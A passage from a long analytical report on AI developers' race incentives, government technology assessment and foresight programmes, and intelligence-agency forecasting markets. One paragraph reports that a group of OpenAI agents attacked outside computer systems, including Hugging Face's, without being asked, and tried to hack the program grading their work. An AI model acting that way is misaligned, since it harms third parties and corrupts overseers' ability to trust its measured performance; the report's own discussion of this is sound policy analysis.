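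The warning could also come too late, since ordinary AI development probably advances building more than understanding. Current training methods need far more examples than people do, and good examples of strategic judgment are scarce. A method that let models learn judgment from a few examples would probably also make them better at everything else, which could bring the intelligence explosion closer. Advocates reply that people could collect better feedback on strategic reasoning, or build checking systems around existing models without making the models more powerful. Nobody has yet shown that either would be enough.

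### What the developers' warnings are worth

The best-known evidence that AI developers race because of incentives rather than ignorance dates from May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies went on to build much more powerful systems. Elon Musk signed a letter asking for a six-month pause and founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

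This is weaker evidence for the incentive diagnosis than it looks, because the statement gave no probability. A developer who put the danger at 5% and one who put it at 20% could both have signed it sincerely, and in the game these beliefs lead to different choices. Some signatories may also have worried about extinction in general but underestimated the chance that their own company would cause it.

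They may also have had other reasons to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that researchers could not have made good use of a pause in 2023. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He also argues that a careful company that stays out of the field leaves it to authoritarian governments. A person who believes this can understand the danger, ignore the profits and still build AI. The belief is very convenient for the head of an AI company, but it may still be true.

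Warnings can also be good for business. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the call was genuine. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion when its head, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that froze the companies in place would suit the leading company. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, and concludes that the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

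An AI developer's sacrifices are much better evidence of sincerity than its statements. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80% of sincere leaders warn the public about AI, and that 60% of insincere ones do too because they want attention or favourable rules. A listener who starts out thinking a leader is equally likely to be sincere or insincere should put the chance of sincerity at 57% after hearing a warning. Now suppose that 30% of sincere leaders but only 5% of insincere ones would give up a year's lead over rivals. If the same listener saw a leader do this instead, the figure should be 86%.

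### What developers promised and did

The companies' promises to stop have become more conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety rules so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to halt training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued. Amodei had earlier given at least one funder the impression that Anthropic would not release models that advanced the frontier, although the company never firmly committed to this in public. He now says that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards more effectively if it is in the lead.

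Both companies referred to what their rivals might do, as we would expect if incentives drive the race. Companies racing from ignorance wouldn't need these explanations, because they could say that the danger was smaller than they had feared. We can't tell from the explanations whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both, a company's best reply to a rival that races is to race too.

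The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that many of the people involved think they are in a stag hunt. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described a deadly race that no individual actor is willing to leave. Another, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Knowing that rivals are worried could be decisive in a stag hunt, but it wouldn't make it safe to stop in a prisoner's dilemma, so his reason would be a strange one there.

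Amodei's own change of mind is the best evidence in 2026 that AI developers race from ignorance. By September he had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly. Both of his reasons were new information. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk quickly agreed with Amodei and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees the company was considering slowing down.

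But the new information changed what Amodei said much more than what his company did alone. His plan had three steps, and Anthropic took only the first by itself, promising outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Limits on the pace of progress were to come from agreements, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. He wanted developers to gain time without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead. A developer in a stag hunt would behave this way after learning that p was higher than it had thought. Similarly, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its computing power, and said it would expect them to shift if developers coordinated.

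A few actions did cost money. OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen the safeguards, and Anthropic later held back new advanced models for a similar reason. These delays show that developers will sometimes act alone on what they learn about a particular model, which the simplest version of the incentive diagnosis doesn't predict. But the delays were in selling models, and a company can continue its research while it waits. In the second part of his essay, Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping for that reason would be the clearest test of the ignorance diagnosis, but it has not happened.

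Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. He objects more strongly to leading the race in order to improve it, because this makes everyone else race faster and a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### Sharing secrets

In the autumn of 2026 developers also began to publish measurements of their own progress. The most revealing was pretraining loss, which falls as models improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a suspicion that the change is partly an artefact of the measurement,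 and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. If the figures are right, OpenAI sped up sharply in the year its leaders began to talk about slowing down, but the acceleration began in about February, months before that talk. If loss kept falling as fast through 2027, that would be better evidence that fear had not changed their behaviour.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for the same kind of acceleration inside Anthropic. According to Salvaggio, it estimated that a year's improvement in the company's benchmark scores would previously have taken two years, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up, with substantial uncertainty, to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, the company said,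 it could help other developers go faster. A company would have good reason to keep such methods secret whether it wanted to slow the race or win it, but in either case competition kept the public from seeing most of the best evidence of how fast the race is going.

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in a small way by each publishing loss figures. OpenAI went first, despite the risk. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and twelve days after Pachocki's article, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, saying that he was responding in kind.

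The companies have exchanged information about capability, which makes a close race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because a company that learns its rival is just behind may cut corners to stay ahead. But the teams in the model can't make agreements. Pachocki wants to use the measurements to set common limits, and companies can hardly keep to a limit that nobody can measure. The exchange will probably make the race safer if an agreement follows, but may make it more dangerous otherwise.

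The proposed limits also show how incentives to race can persist after an agreement. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic therefore warned that companies under a limit on loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or use the time to find better training methods. Anthropic evidently expects some companies to look for such loopholes. Companies that had raced only from ignorance would have no reason to do so once they understood the danger.

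Governments have so far done less than the companies. When the White House hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026, it took steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this, but also wants the United States to keep restricting the technology that China can buy. A hotline could prevent a war over a misunderstood accident, and it suggests that both governments see some danger, but it doesn't limit how fast either builds AI. If incentives drive the race, the talks would produce only friendly statements and measures that require little sacrifice for as long as each government thinks it can gain by racing. If the two countries are in a stag hunt, a hotline is a sensible way to begin building trust, and the first sign of success would be an agreement that required both to give something up.

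## What government foresight and technology assessment changed

Governments have paid for organised advice about the future for more than fifty years, so the advocates' plan has precedents. Finnveden modelled his proposed non-partisan AI agency on the Congressional Budget Office, which still exists. A closer precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress founded in 1972 to study new technology and closed in 1995. Britain has its own foresight programme, and both countries rehearsed their response to a flu pandemic shortly before Covid-19.

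Advice of this kind can fail because the analysis is wrong, because the right people never read it, or because they read it and decide what they would have decided anyway. Better AI forecasts would help most with wrong analysis, so it matters how often past advice failed for that reason.

### A technology agency for Congress

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely because it no longer trusted the executive branch. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* recounts that the Johnson administration had misled Congress about Vietnam, and that members were voting on supersonic aircraft and missile defences with little technical advice of their own. They wanted the new office to give them early notice of the good and bad effects of technologies.

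Members of Congress chose nearly all of the subjects that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied. A committee chair would ask for a study, the committee's senior minority member had to agree, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, had to approve it. A small team then spent 18 to 24 months and about half a million dollars on the study. The team consulted an advisory panel that included people on opposing sides, and outside critics reviewed its work. OTA had only about 200 staff at its largest, but it drew on perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. Its reports offered a range of options without recommending one, so that members of either party could use them.

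*The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service report, counts about 750 OTA publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. A few clearly contributed to decisions. In 1983 OTA reviewed the research on lie detectors and found no scientific support for using them to screen staff. Five years later Congress strictly limited their use by employers, and The New Atlantis gives the report much of the credit. In 1994 OTA examined a plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers for the Social Security Administration. It judged the equipment sound but found that officials had not thought enough about how they would use it. Congress worked from OTA's options and saved several hundred million dollars, more than OTA cost in a decade.

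The New Atlantis also connects OTA reports with laws on trucking, displaced workers, preventive healthcare and defence spending after the Cold War. But a law that follows a report might have passed without it. OTA also sometimes persuaded Congress to drop a bill or do nothing, and that influence is even harder to trace.

Nobody knows how many of the reports members read. In surveys, most congressional staff called them useful. OTA gave briefings in person and wrote one-page summaries, but one representative asked for the page to be double-spaced, and a senator asked whether the summaries could fit on an index card. Even if few members read the reports, this may not have mattered much, since a member could act on a report that only an aide had read.

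OTA's most disputed work concerned President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. A 1984 paper, written by a contractor without the usual advisory panel, concluded that a working shield was too unlikely to base policy on. A much longer report in 1988 concluded that the system could at best destroy a modest fraction of the incoming missiles. Democrats used that report to argue for cutting the programme, and many Republicans never forgave the agency. A paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of trying to discredit the plan but also praised the agency's independence and quality control. Rush Holt, a physicist and former member of Congress, later said that the technology plainly wouldn't work as its supporters claimed. The United States never built the shield, so nobody could observe whether it would have worked.

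Critics also complained that the reports came too late. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said they often arrived well after Congress had decided. Former staff replied that OTA mostly studied slow-moving problems rather than immediate threats. Other critics thought OTA duplicated the work of other agencies, or remembered a 1977 dispute over whether Senator Edward Kennedy was filling it with his own people.

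Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $20 million a year, roughly 1% of Congress's budget, so closing it saved little but showed that Republicans were serious. The agency had mainly served committee chairs, and the many new members hardly knew it existed. It closed in September 1995.

This history partly tests Finnveden's idea that rivals should agree on a source of analysis before they know what it will conclude. Congress did almost exactly that when it gave the two parties equal control of OTA. The agreement lasted 23 years, until a party that the reports had embarrassed took power. An AI agency that survived half as long might still cover the years that matter most.

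Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the agency just by funding it. The House voted to provide $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. Congress has instead built up a similar service in its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), starting with a pilot study of biometric border checks in 2002. GAO published 16 technology assessments in the next 18 years, while OTA at its peak had published 20 to 30 reports a year. In 2019 GAO set up a larger science office and planned to expand it from 49 staff to as many as 140.

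In 2018, Congress ordered a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, which recommended strengthening the existing agencies and hiring more science advisers for committees. The review found that the number of committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, which left fewer people to read any analysis. A new source of reports, human or AI, would not by itself fix that shortage of readers.

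### Eight British projects

Britain's Foresight programme brings scientists and officials together to look decades ahead at a problem, with the backing of the government's chief scientific adviser. In 2008 it paid a team at the London School of Economics to find out what eight of its projects had achieved. The team's report, *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008), draws on fifty interviews, online surveys and a search of the press. The team also counted references to each project on government, university and other websites, and asked independent academics to review the flooding project.

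| Effect the reviewers found | Projects |
|---|---|
| Major in most sectors | Flooding (2004), obesity (2007) |
| Major but uneven | Infectious diseases (2006), brain science and addiction (2005) |
| Moderate in some sectors | Cognitive systems (2002), cyber trust and crime (2004), intelligent transport infrastructure (2006) |
| Low or uncertain | Electromagnetic spectrum (2004) |

The customer paid for this review, and many of the people interviewed had worked on the projects or helped to oversee them. But the reviewers questioned what they heard. One researcher told them that the transport department had built Foresight's scenarios into its business planning, and they could find nobody at the department to confirm it.

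Their ratings also depended partly on how visible a report was, which is a poor measure of influence. Many government websites mentioned the brain science project, but in interviews the reviewers struggled to find anything specific it had changed. One person said "there was a fanfare and then it went flat". The infectious diseases project had fewer obvious effects on national strategy but a more definite result. It introduced government plant scientists to experts in animal and human disease, and they went on to develop a handheld device for diagnosing diseases in the field, with £1.5 million of public money. One of the scientists said they would not have thought of it otherwise.

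The effects were strongest in central government and universities. Survey respondents rated the programme's impact on central government at 5.2 out of 7 and on local government at 3.5, though 40% weren't sure about local government. They gave charities one of the lowest scores, but they were mostly scientists, who may rarely have dealt with charities. The website counts put charities near the top, and several charities told the reviewers that they used the reports in their campaigns.

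### The flooding project

The best-known success began after serious floods in 2000 alarmed ministers. Starting in late 2002, a Foresight team spent four months deciding which questions to ask, then estimated flood damage under four futures for British society. In the worst case, annual losses could reach £27 billion by the 2080s if policy did not change. A mixture of engineering, better planning and financial incentives could keep average losses to about £2 billion a year.

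The team adapted much of this from flood-risk modelling that the environment department, Defra, had already begun. The reviewers could not check a forecast for the 2080s, but by 2008 one official thought the necessary defences would cost about twice as much as the team had predicted. The analysis was therefore flawed, though its error made the problem look cheaper to solve, not less serious.

Officials certainly read the flooding project's work. It accounted for about a third of the references to the eight projects that the reviewers found on government websites, and one senior official said the department "loved it to death". In 2005 the government published a flood strategy that adopted the team's mixture of measures. People had discussed this approach before, but officials credited Foresight with making it normal in government, which is a good example of conceptual use.

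The Treasury also agreed to spend more on flood defences. This was the only one of the eight cases where the reviewers could find a specific effect on a Treasury decision. Dunleavy and colleagues give conflicting figures for the increase. In one place the budget rises from £500 million to £800 million a year, and in another an extra £200 million brings the total to £800 million over three years. Nobody they interviewed thought Foresight alone had won the money. One official put its share of the influence on policy at 30 to 40 per cent, and another said the department would have got round to a similar study eventually.

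The team had taken care not to offend the people it hoped to influence. It made no formal recommendations, and one participant thought it was probably good that Defra believed the ideas were its own. An academic told the reviewers that the study had deliberately presented its results confusingly so that the Treasury would not be alarmed by the cost. If so, the analysts gained influence partly by being less clear, which fits poorly with the expectation that clearer forecasts produce better decisions.

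### Rehearsals for a pandemic

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic in Britain. They included ministers, officials from 13 government departments, health workers and local emergency planners. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, with a vaccine ordered but not yet available. In it, up to half the population would catch the disease and 200,000 to 400,000 people would die.

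Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report on the exercise, concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and listed 22 lessons. Some plans were out of date, some existed only in the memories of staff, and nobody had an overview of them all. Local planners doubted that social care could cope if hospitals moved patients there to free beds.

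Much of this proved accurate. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, and in the spring of 2020 care homes struggled badly as hospitals discharged patients into them. But the exercise had left out the most important question, which was how to prevent a disease from spreading widely. The UK government's *Annex A* (2020) explains that it was not designed to answer that question or to consider other kinds of pandemic. The planners started it in the seventh week, and so assumed that the virus was already everywhere. Participants practised treating and burying victims, but not testing people and tracing their contacts.

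Too few people saw the results. The report remained secret until someone leaked it to The Guardian in May 2020 (BreakingNews.ie, *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals*, 2020). In *Lloyd*, an article for a local government magazine, Peters reports evidence that Whitehall had withheld the lessons from councils. Councils particularly needed the warning about social care because they are responsible for much of it.

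The government says that it accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. It has one good example, a pandemic flu bill that officials drafted after the exercise. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) says this draft let ministers adapt legislation quickly when Covid-19 arrived. Another response was Exercise Pica, which in 2018 rehearsed how family doctors and other primary care services would cope, because Cygnus had not covered them (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023).

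The UK Covid-19 Inquiry was much more critical. Its chair, Heather Hallett, found serious errors by the state, according to the inquiry's *Chair's Statement*. The inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) has a section on "a lack of action" after exercises, and NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts, summarises one finding as a failure to learn fully from the exercises. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the government says it took the recommendations forward in its plans, and a department can rewrite its plans without hiring nurses or buying masks.

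Hallett's remedies address secrecy and delay as well as poor analysis. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that she wants governments to publish the lessons of each exercise within three months and a plan of action within six. According to NEN's *COVID verdict*, she concluded in a later report that better preparation would have spared the country some of the pandemic's human and economic harm.

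The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. The health department, other federal agencies and twelve states practiced responding to an imaginary new flu virus that tourists had brought home from China. In the scenario, the virus made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. The department's draft report that October found that agencies were unsure who was in charge and lacked money for a response, and that the country could not make enough protective equipment and ventilators. The public learned of the report the following March, when The New York Times published it during the predicted shortages.

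Crimson Contagion was probably a more accurate warning than Cygnus, but it is weaker evidence that governments ignore advice. Officials had only a few months between its draft report and the first American cases, too little time to build factories, while British ministers had more than three years after Cygnus.

### Few people have checked

These cases are unusual because somebody investigated what happened afterwards. *Impact of technology foresight* (Cassingena Harper, 2013), a review of national foresight programmes around the world published by the innovation foundation Nesta, found few formal evaluations and limited evidence of any effect on policy. The evaluations gave some support for using foresight to set research priorities and help people agree on a direction, but hardly any checked whether the predictions came true. Japan is the exception. It has surveyed experts about future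 technology for decades, and their forecasts have been reasonably accurate, though accuracy has varied by field.

Eight years later, the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) also found limited evidence of foresight's effects. The Government Office for Science, which runs the Foresight programme, commissioned the study, which covered eight countries. Policymakers said they valued foresight, but it was much harder to link a particular study to a particular policy change. The researchers noted that many governments had identified pandemics as a major threat and then failed to act or to keep paying attention. As a sign of success, they mentioned that Singapore, which has one of the oldest foresight programmes, recovered from the 2008 financial crisis faster than other countries. But this is weak evidence that foresight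 helped, because Singapore differs from other countries in many other ways.

In 2026 Laura De Vito and Gaia Taffoni asked why officials so rarely treat foresight as evidence. *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026), a summary by ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, lists four obstacles. There is no agreed standard for a good foresight study. A story about the future gives officials no immediate course of action. Many readers don't know how to interpret scenarios, and busy people can't spare the days or weeks a proper exercise takes. In her slides for a talk, *Rethinking Evidence Use* (2026), Taffoni adds that foresight often appears as a background report or a one-off exercise, unconnected to how governments evaluate their policies.

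De Vito and Taffoni recommend studies that test their conclusions against several possible futures, meet the needs of their users, and include participants with different backgrounds. The advice is sensible, and the flooding project followed most of it. But their paper offers a framework and doesn't measure how much these qualities increase a study's influence. OTA had many of these qualities, and they did not protect it from politicians who disliked its conclusions.

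### Why impact is hard to prove

An event that prompts a study often prompts a change in policy too. The floods of 2000 led ministers to plan a new strategy while the Foresight team was at work, so spending might have risen without the team. If the study only brought the new strategy forward by two years, it deserves credit for two years of better flood protection, not for everything that followed. We can't observe what would have happened without the study. Successes can also go unnoticed because the disasters they prevent never happen.

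Famous cases make the problem worse. Suppose officials rehearse 40 emergencies over a decade and the government prepares properly for 20 of them. Each emergency has a 10% chance of happening, whether or not the government is ready. On average four happen, and the government is ready for two. Those two become minor incidents that the public soon forgets, while the other two become disasters. Each disaster leads to an inquiry, which finds that the government ignored a warning. Somebody who learned about foresight only from inquiries would conclude that governments always ignore warnings, even though this one acted on half of them.

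Supporters can make the opposite mistake by generalizing from successes. The flooding project was the only one of eight that the reviewers could connect to a Treasury decision, so anyone who knew only that project would overestimate how often foresight shapes national budgets. Historians trace laws to only a handful of OTA's 750 publications. Some of the others were useful because they informed debates or stopped bad bills, but the lie detector report is a poor guide to what a typical OTA report achieved.

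Cygnus and the flooding project therefore show what can happen, but not how often. The review of the eight British projects is better evidence of that because it covers failures as well as successes. It ranked the obesity report as one of the two most influential projects, but it was finished only seven months after that report came out, and some of the experts interviewed for it already doubted that the health department could deliver what the report recommended.

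### What the successes had in common

The clearest successes came when policymakers were about to make a decision. Congress was considering a billion-dollar computer plan, and Defra was already writing a flood strategy. The British government published its obesity strategy three months after Foresight's report, and some of the same people had guided both. Cassingena Harper likewise found that foresight helps most when it fits the timetable of the policymakers who will use it.

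The successful studies also dealt with problems that were the responsibility of a body with the power to act. Defra and its agencies could change how the country managed floods, and Congress could pass a law about lie detectors. No single department was responsible for the electromagnetic spectrum, and Dunleavy and colleagues found little that the spectrum project had changed. Cygnus involved 13 departments and many local bodies, each of which could reasonably expect another to act first.

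Most of these studies answered a fairly narrow question, often included costs, and left the choice to the people in charge. Involving those people early seems to have helped but was not enough. Ministers chaired meetings during Cygnus, so they had seen the weaknesses for themselves.

Poor analysis was seldom the main obstacle. It mattered in Cygnus, where a wiser adviser might have asked what would happen if the next pandemic was not flu. AI could also have resolved the complaint that OTA was too slow, if it could do in a few days what took the agency's staff 18 months. But many of the studies that achieved little were not tied to a pending decision, and nobody had a clear duty to respond to them, so faster or more accurate reports would have achieved just as little.

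## What forecasting programmes in intelligence agencies changed

Intelligence agencies offer a more direct test of whether accuracy is enough, because researchers can score a forecast once they know what happened. From 2010, American agencies paid for two systems that combined many people's forecasts. Both appear to have been more accurate than ordinary analysis, but the agencies hardly used them.

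### How a crowd produces a probability

A prediction market turns opinions into a price. Suppose a share pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and nothing if it doesn't. At 60 cents, someone who thinks a test is 75% likely will buy, which pushes the price up, and someone who thinks it is 40% likely will sell, which pushes it down. If the price settles at 60 cents, the market's estimate of the chance of a test is about 60%.

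In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly and an algorithm combines them. The result is usually more accurate than a simple average if the algorithm gives more weight to people with a good record and then moves the combined figure away from 50%. Moving it away from 50% makes sense because people often hold different evidence. If five people with different evidence each arrive at 70%, all the evidence together probably justifies a higher figure.

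Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. They count 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the one that didn't, subtract the forecast probability of each, and add up the squares of the differences. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) give the example of a forecaster who says 75% for an event that then happens:

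(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

If the event had not happened, the score would have been 1.125. Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 75% likely can expect an average score of 0.375 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.5 by claiming to be certain.

### The market and the tournament

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market in 2010. It ran on a classified network, and participants traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts before the funding expired in 2020, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and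 Horowitz, 2022).

IARPA also funded a forecasting tournament, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), from 2010 to 2015. Five teams recruited forecasters and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues credit its win to training, teamwork and "tracking" (putting the best forecasters together in elite teams). Each year the project gave its top 2% of forecasters the title "superforecaster".

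Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that the training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group. Selecting the best forecasters worked because their success was not mainly luck. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters' skill was surprisingly consistent over two years, in more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events.

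### How much more accurate were they?

Intelligence reports seldom contain numbers, so they are hard to compare with a prediction market. To make the comparison, researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted matching questions on the classified market. Five experienced analysts then read the reports and estimated the probability that each forecast implied. The market's forecasts were wrong by 30 percentage points on average, and the analysts' estimates by 42. Where at least two analysts had read the same report, their estimates differed by 50 points or more on about a quarter of the questions, so two policymakers could have read the same report and come away with opposite expectations.

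The same vagueness makes the comparison less reliable. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the research consultancy Arb notes the criticism that readers who were better forecasters also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports, so their own opinions may have influenced how they interpreted them. The five readers' own opinions were about as accurate as the market. The market may therefore have improved more on analysts' writing than on their thinking. That would still have been useful, since policymakers receive the written reports.

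The tournament allowed a cleaner comparison because both sides gave numerical forecasts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. A similar figure became famous as proof that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler explain that nobody has the data to support that claim. The winning method combined superforecasters with ordinary participants, and nobody compared individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

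Arb found that much of the outside forecasters' advantage came from the method of combining forecasts. When they also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs, and a simple average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse. The researchers had also chosen the winning algorithm after seeing the results, which slightly overstates its accuracy, although several others were almost as accurate. One reader of Arb's review added that the analysts may not have been experts on the questions they answered, since a specialist in the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the rouble.

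The tournament suggests that the agencies could have improved their forecasts by combining their own analysts' opinions better. It doesn't show that outsiders understand the world better than analysts do.

### Why the agencies made so little use of them

One of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market. Even 20 reports would be only one for every 9,500 forecasts. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use results from prediction polls in a finished report, though the agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material. A count of citations would miss any analysts who looked at the market and changed their minds but didn't cite it.

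No agency took on the market permanently either. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods rather than run a finished one.

To find out what had gone wrong, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals in 2021 and 2022. The interviewees' jobs had ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers grouped the answers under five possible barriers.

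| Barrier | Interviewees who named it | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest in probabilities | 56% | Policymakers did not see how a number would help them act |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% | Too few people knew the forecasts' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new system |
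| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted a method they could not follow |

Part of the political problem was neglect. One interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Some people also had reasons to dislike the market, which gave a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's and could create a record of who had been wrong. Middle managers could avoid that risk by ignoring the market.

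Policymakers had their own objections. One interviewee said that most serious foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought the designers had made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful" by asking about what they could measure instead of what policymakers needed to know. Similarly, Adam Siegel said in the 2026 dispute over forecasting grants that inaccurate predictions were never the reason his customers left.

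Nearly half of the interviewees thought a better-known record would have helped. One former analyst had assumed that the market was for bored colleagues with no real job. Analysts also had little to compare the market's record with. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the American agencies do not systematically check the accuracy of their own estimates. An analyst who has never seen accuracy scores for ordinary reports can't know that the market does better, and an agency that fears embarrassment has little reason to produce them.

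Samotin and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in their study. They found most interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or academic contacts, so the group probably doesn't represent intelligence officers in general. They started with five explanations and might have missed others. They also relied on interviewees' beliefs about what had gone wrong, which may be mistaken.

The percentages are also less exact than they look. The researchers mainly asked how to make future forecasting projects permanent, so they had to infer past barriers from the answers. They counted an answer towards a barrier if any one of them thought it was relevant. The differences among the top three barriers are too small to be statistically significant in a group of 25, but the gap between those three and the bottom two is much too large to be chance.

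Poor explanation may have mattered more than the 8% suggests. People who have never tried a tool rarely complain that it is hard to use. When the researchers asked what information should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method, and others wanted to know who the forecasters were. One said that policymakers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, but the researchers treated this as a lack of interest.

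Many interviewees believed that one powerful supporter could overcome both the politics and the lack of interest. If a few crowd forecasts appeared in the President's Daily Brief, for example, other offices might start using them in the hope of having the same influence. This is plausible, but a tool that depends on one official can lose its support when that official changes jobs. A rule requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them would last longer. When the researchers asked about such a rule, 60% agreed with it, but others feared that analysts would treat it as a formality.

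### Britain and the later American attempts

Unlike the American market, Britain's forecasting programme, Cosmic Bazaar, had an owner. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a government office, ran it to make intelligence analysis more rigorous. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme that was starting to work with it. The two programmes planned to ask their forecasters the same questions about subjects such as biofuels and AI, and to study where the answers differed. The participation figures show that officials were willing to make forecasts, but not whether anyone used the forecasts to make decisions.

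In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a company to supply and manage a crowd forecasting platform for "high priority questions". It did not say whether the platform would replace Cosmic Bazaar or what had become of the earlier system. The advertisement suggests that British officials still saw a use for crowd forecasts.

INFER has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and American experts continue to ask the agencies to try again. In *Intelligence After Next*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, Stratman, Patel and Scannell recommend a large crowd platform as one part of the agencies' methods. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo written for the administration that took office in 2025, proposes that MITRE or RAND run a pilot. According to the memo, attempts to bring forecasting into intelligence work "have fallen flat due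 in large part to internal politics". It adds that IARPA's tournaments needed many questions quickly, and so favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve over those that mattered to policy.

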